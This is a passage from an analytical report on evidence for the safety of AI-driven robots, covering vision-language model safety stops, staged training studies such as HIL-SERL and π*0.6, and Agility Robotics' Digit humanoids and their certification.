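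An error rate of 7% is also high for a safety function. Suppose someone comes within a metre of the robot ten times an hour, the model judges each encounter once, and half of its errors are missed people. The robot would then miss someone about once every three hours, or 350,000 times in a million hours. Performance level b, the usual requirement for the weakest class of industrial robot, allows at most ten dangerous failures in a million hours. Checking more images would catch some of these errors, but a model that overlooks a kneeling fitter in one image may well overlook the same fitter in the next.

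The robot may not receive its next camera image soon enough to recognise a danger. According to Utomo, the model's streaming interface accepts only one image per second. In that time a person can walk 1.6 metres, which is enough to go from outside the one-metre zone to touching the robot.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. It doesn't report how many times Google tried this or how often it failed. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) calls such a stop a key requirement of standards for collaborative robots. Yet the *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) tells users not to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. That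 would rule out using the model as the only thing that stops a robot beside a person, though it could still add caution on top of a conventional safety system.

Of these results, only the humanoid's stop involved a physical robot near a person, and it concerned distance, which engineers could already handle with a sensor. The tests of judgement used written scenes. The tests of noticing mostly used generated pictures and videos, apart from the video call, in which a person held the camera. The tests of safe movement ran mainly in simulation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* mentions one evaluation in which a leading model controlled a real robot's gripper directly, and the researchers had to halt it after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

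Google has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which comes closer to a robot's actual work. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the benchmark tests whether an agent refuses tasks that break its limits, triggers a protective stop when a person comes too close or hardware fails, avoids giving the movement model tasks it probably can't do, and asks for help when an instruction is unclear. The launch posts give no scores for it.

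Researchers could run a physical test of the hot pan without endangering anyone. They could fill the pan with warm coloured water, stand a child-sized mannequin by the table, and count how often the robot leaves the handle within the mannequin's reach.

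## Has training robots in stages been shown to make them safer?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that could answer this question. Gu and colleagues proposed their three stages without testing them. Other researchers train real robots in stages, and those robots often do their jobs better than robots that skipped a stage. But these researchers mostly measure success and speed, and rarely record whether the robot endangered anyone.

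### What a fair test would need

A laboratory could test the three stages on robot arms that hand tools to fitters. One group of arms would explore, then learn people's preferences, then practise handovers with people. A second group would get the same hours of practice and the same amount of people's time, but with all three stages mixed together from the first day. A third would learn preferences before exploring. People who had taken no part in the training would then work with the arms, without knowing how each had been trained.

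The groups being compared need equal practice, because a robot with an extra training stage usually also gets extra data, which could explain any improvement. Each group also needs several arms trained from scratch, since the same training can produce a good policy on one run and a poor one on the next.

All the arms would need the same shield and force limits to protect the participants. Serious injuries should then be very rare in every group, so the researchers would have to measure warning signs, such as how often the shield intervened, how hard the arm pressed when it touched someone and how often it held out a tool blade-first. They could also test the finished policies on a crash dummy with the shield off. Participants would rate how safe they felt. The researchers would also record successful handovers, because an arm that had only learned to keep its distance would look safe on the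 other measures.

This would be a large study. If staging cut the share of dangerous handovers from 2% to 1%, the researchers would need about 2,300 handovers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 30 handovers per person, as in the *ContactRL* study, that means about 77 people per group and 230 in all. The number needed would be higher in practice, because handovers by the same arm or to the same person tend to be similar.

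The closest published study is much smaller. *Enhancing team performance with transfer-learning during real-world human-robot collaboration* (2022) randomly assigned 17 people to work with a real robot that either reused knowledge from earlier training or did not. Each person used a keyboard to move the robot's tool towards or away from their body, while the robot controlled the other axis. The researchers excluded one person as an outlier, leaving eight in each group. The study compared robots with and without an earlier training stage, but its subject was team performance, and 16 people are far too few to reveal a rare danger.

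*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) studied 26 people as they taught a robot in several phases. It measured how long they took to give ten successful demonstrations, and how much the robot's final success rate improved after they received guidance on teaching. A robot could do well on both measures and still move dangerously.

### Staging is common, but comparisons are missing

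For their literature review, Coroiu and colleagues searched one database for papers from 2020 to 2025 on robots that learn from human feedback. They screened 199 records and kept 20 studies that involved real participants and measured both how people affected the robot and how the robot affected people.

The review concludes that human feedback alone does not produce a robot that performs well enough. Developers usually train the robot in simulation first, sometimes with a program that imitates human ratings, and bring in real people later. The review cites five studies that trained the robot before collecting human feedback and four that used synthetic feedback. One study is in both groups, so at least eight of the 20 studies staged their training in some way.

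This shows that staging is common, and it may well be good practice. But the review reports no comparison between robots trained in stages and robots trained without them, so its conclusion rests on what developers chose to do. The conclusion is also about performance rather than safety. Only four of the 20 studies looked at robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions, and two of those four are among the eight that staged training. One study measured trust and another measured perceived safety.

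Another weakness is that ten of the studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Five were larger, but their participants did not represent the robots' eventual users, according to Coroiu and colleagues. The review may also have missed relevant work, because it searched only one database and researchers in this young field do not yet agree on terms.

Starting in simulation keeps people away from the robot while it is at its clumsiest, a benefit that hardly needs an experiment to confirm. The steadily improving arm in an earlier example touched people about 300 times in 1,000 episodes. If the first 500 episodes were simulated, it would touch people about 100 times, assuming everything it learned in simulation worked on the real arm. The air hockey robot's poor results on a real table show how badly that assumption can fail.

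Even when the assumption holds, the benefit applies to the training period. Once trained, the arm may be no safer than one that learned everything beside people, and it could work beside them for years.

### Removing a stage from a real robot

Some robotics papers test what happens when a training stage is left out. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which describes a system called HIL-SERL, is old by the field's standards, but its tests are unusually clear.

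A person first steered the robot by remote control for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure for the reward classifier. The person then demonstrated the task 20 to 30 times. Finally, the robot practised by reinforcement learning while the person watched and took over when it got stuck or ran into trouble. The person stepped in often at first and less as the robot improved. Most tasks took one to two and a half hours.

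On three of the tasks, the researchers also trained the robot without some of this help:

| Human help | Inserting a memory card | Fitting a car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The robot trained with corrections always succeeded at the dashboard task, while the one trained without them always failed, despite having many more demonstrations to learn from. Corrections were unnecessary for flipping, a quick movement that a person can hardly correct halfway through.

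These results show that a robot needs certain kinds of help to succeed, but they don't show that the help has to come in a particular order. The kinds of help also overlapped. The program drew half of every batch of training data from a store of human demonstrations and corrections until training finished. This supports the earlier suggestion that developers should treat the stages as layers that stay active.

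The paper covers danger in much less detail. The researchers used a controller that limited the arm's movements during contact, so that the robot could safely try random actions, and they note that training did not damage the delicate computer parts. The operator was close enough to reset some tasks by hand. In later demonstrations, people pulled the gripper open and moved the circuit board while the robot was working. The researchers measured success, time per task and how often the operator stepped in, but not contacts with people or the forces involved.

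The share of time operators spent intervening fell to zero. This mostly shows that the robot had become competent, and is weaker evidence that it had become safer, because operators took over to help the robot learn as well as to prevent trouble.

The gain in speed could make the robot more dangerous. It finished its tasks in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for robots that only imitated people. If the arm did this only by moving 1.8 times as fast, a collision would involve more than three times the energy. Some of the gain presumably came from pausing less, which wouldn't add to the energy of a collision, but the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

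More recent work keeps the same priorities. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 demonstrations on a real arm, continues with practice and human corrections, and measures success, intervention and efficiency. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) makes two reasonable criticisms of HIL-SERL and its successors, both about performance: they learn each task as a whole instead of breaking it into parts, and they don't explicitly deal with changes in what the cameras see.

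### Practice in kitchens, homes and factories

The American company Physical Intelligence applied a similar recipe to a much larger model, π*0.6. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *A VLA That Learns From Experience*, describe its training (a VLA is a vision-language-action model):

1. The model learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks on many robots. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before a task succeeds.
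2. The model learns one job, such as folding laundry, from demonstrations of that job.
3. Robots attempt the job. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake. The second network estimates which actions did better than expected, and the model learns to favour them.

The researchers can repeat the last step. *ExToken* (2026) explains that the method lets the model learn from poor attempts as well as good ones.

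Amin and colleagues compared the model at different points in this process. On the two hardest jobs, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded at least 90% of the time on every job except the varied laundry. It made espresso for 13 hours without a break, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging.

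The comparison cannot separate the effect of staging from the effect of more data, because each later version had also seen more examples. The researchers used identical data when they tested their learning algorithm against two others. Theirs did best, but that test compared algorithms and did not measure the effect of staging.

The training also differs from a child's development in a way that matters for the three-stage proposal. After each round of practice, the researchers discarded the practised model instead of developing it further. They went back to the model from the first step and retrained it on all the data for the job, which they found helped prevent the model from drifting over several rounds.

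In box assembly, the robot's successes per hour fell after the first round of practice, then rose to twice the original level after the second. A factory that used every new version would have had a less productive robot for a while. Safety could also decline temporarily, and these measurements would not show it.

This is because the robot loses one point for every step it takes and many points if it fails, so it scores best by succeeding quickly. It loses nothing for passing close to someone's face. In the espresso task, the researchers counted spilling coffee, which is a hazard, as a failure, but they also counted running out of time, so a lower failure rate doesn't show how many spills the training prevented.

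One experiment suggests how such training might make a robot safer. The researchers chose a specific fault, folding a T-shirt with the collar face down, and labelled every attempt with that fault a failure. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. A developer could use the same method to stop a robot from offering knives blade first. The robot would still sometimes offer the blade during training, so it should practise on a dummy hand.

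Training in stages may also make practice less dangerous. Amin and colleagues consider their robot's limited exploration a weakness, because it mostly repeats what it already does, with small random variations and occasional human corrections. Near people, this could be an advantage, since a robot that starts from sensible demonstrations should be less likely to try wild movements. Nobody measured whether their robot made fewer dangerous movements than one trained without those demonstrations.

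People labelled the attempts, corrected mistakes and reset the scene, so they regularly had reason to come near the arms. The paper doesn't report how often the robots touched them or whether bystanders were nearby in the home and the factory.

*Learning to Assist* is the better source for measurements with people at the same table. Its model also had general training before it learned from demonstrations of shared work. The user study counted how often the robot bumped people's hands, as described earlier, and used questionnaires on workload, usability and how fluently the pair worked together. The measures listed did not include perceived safety, and the study did not test what the general training contributed.

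### Behind a barrier first

Companies that sell humanoids use a different kind of stage. They limit where the robot may work and loosen those limits as they gain experience. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes in detail how the company did this with its Digit robots.

The third generation of Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot could fall if it lost contact with the controller. The next version had an onboard safety computer, separate from the main control system, and a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this kind of stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling over. Agility still judged that these measures could not guarantee people's safety, and it kept every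 Digit at its customers' sites behind barriers.

The falling robot is a good argument for this approach. A safety device had introduced a new hazard, and the barriers kept workers away from it while the engineers found a fix. This is one company's account of its own product, but it describes an actual problem and the company's response.

Digit 5, the September 2026 model, is meant to work without barriers, at a safe distance from people. Agility Robotics plans to start with industrial sites, where it can make assumptions about trained workers, then move to shops, hospitals and eventually homes. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that a partner, FORT Robotics, will add a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot, and monitoring that extends beyond the robot's own sensors.

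Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of Digit 5 working around people. The evidence so far consists mostly of statements about plans:

- A speaker in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, apparently from Agility, says of working safely near people that "we have solved it". Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, is more careful in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, where he says the company is still building its safety case.
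- Earlier in 2026, Agility said it was on track to deliver the first humanoid of this kind that year. Customers should now get early access in the first half of 2027.
- According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, the company expects Digit 5 to carry a CE mark, which a product needs for sale in the European Union. An expected mark is not evidence of a completed assessment.
- In November 2025, Agility Robotics announced that Digit had passed a field safety inspection recognised by the US workplace safety regulator. This is the only outside check that the company appears to have announced, and it took place before Digit 5 existed.

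Digit 5 may later undergo a more thorough inspection. Nvidia, which supplies computing hardware and software for Digit's person-detection system, also runs an inspection laboratory for robotic AI. An American accreditation body has confirmed the laboratory's competence and impartiality. Neither Nvidia nor Digit's maker seems to have announced that Digit 5 has passed an inspection there. Even if Digit 5 passes, an assessment by a body that had not supplied the parts would be more convincing. No inspector can yet certify Digit 5 against ISO 25785-1, the international standard for balancing robots, because the standard is unfinished.

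### What 65,000 fenced hours can show

Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Those hours provide a lot of experience with lifting, walking and breakdowns, but little evidence of how safely the robot behaves beside people, because the earlier models had to work behind barriers.

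Even if every hour had counted, the total would be too small to demonstrate performance level b, which allows at most ten dangerous failures in a million hours. If a system for detecting people had run for 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the usual statistical rule would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen fewer than about 46 times in a million hours. Demonstrating level b would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, and Digit 5 would have to start that count from zero because its detection system is new.

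Falls also matter more with Digit 5, which weighs 129 kg. By the rough calculation used earlier for an 80 kg humanoid, it would release about 1,100 joules if it toppled over. According to the Bloomberg report, legged humanoids are less predictable near people than similar wheeled machines and pose a greater safety risk.

Agility could collect much of the missing evidence before it removes the barriers. Workers walk past the transparent walls all day, so the robot could record each time it would have slowed, stopped or sat down for them, while separate sensors recorded where those people were. An independent body could then count the people the robot missed. 150 robots working 20 hours a day would collect 300,000 hours of data in 100 days. People behind a wall don't reach across the robot's path or hand it things, so the company would still need supervised trials on an open floor before relying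 on the result.
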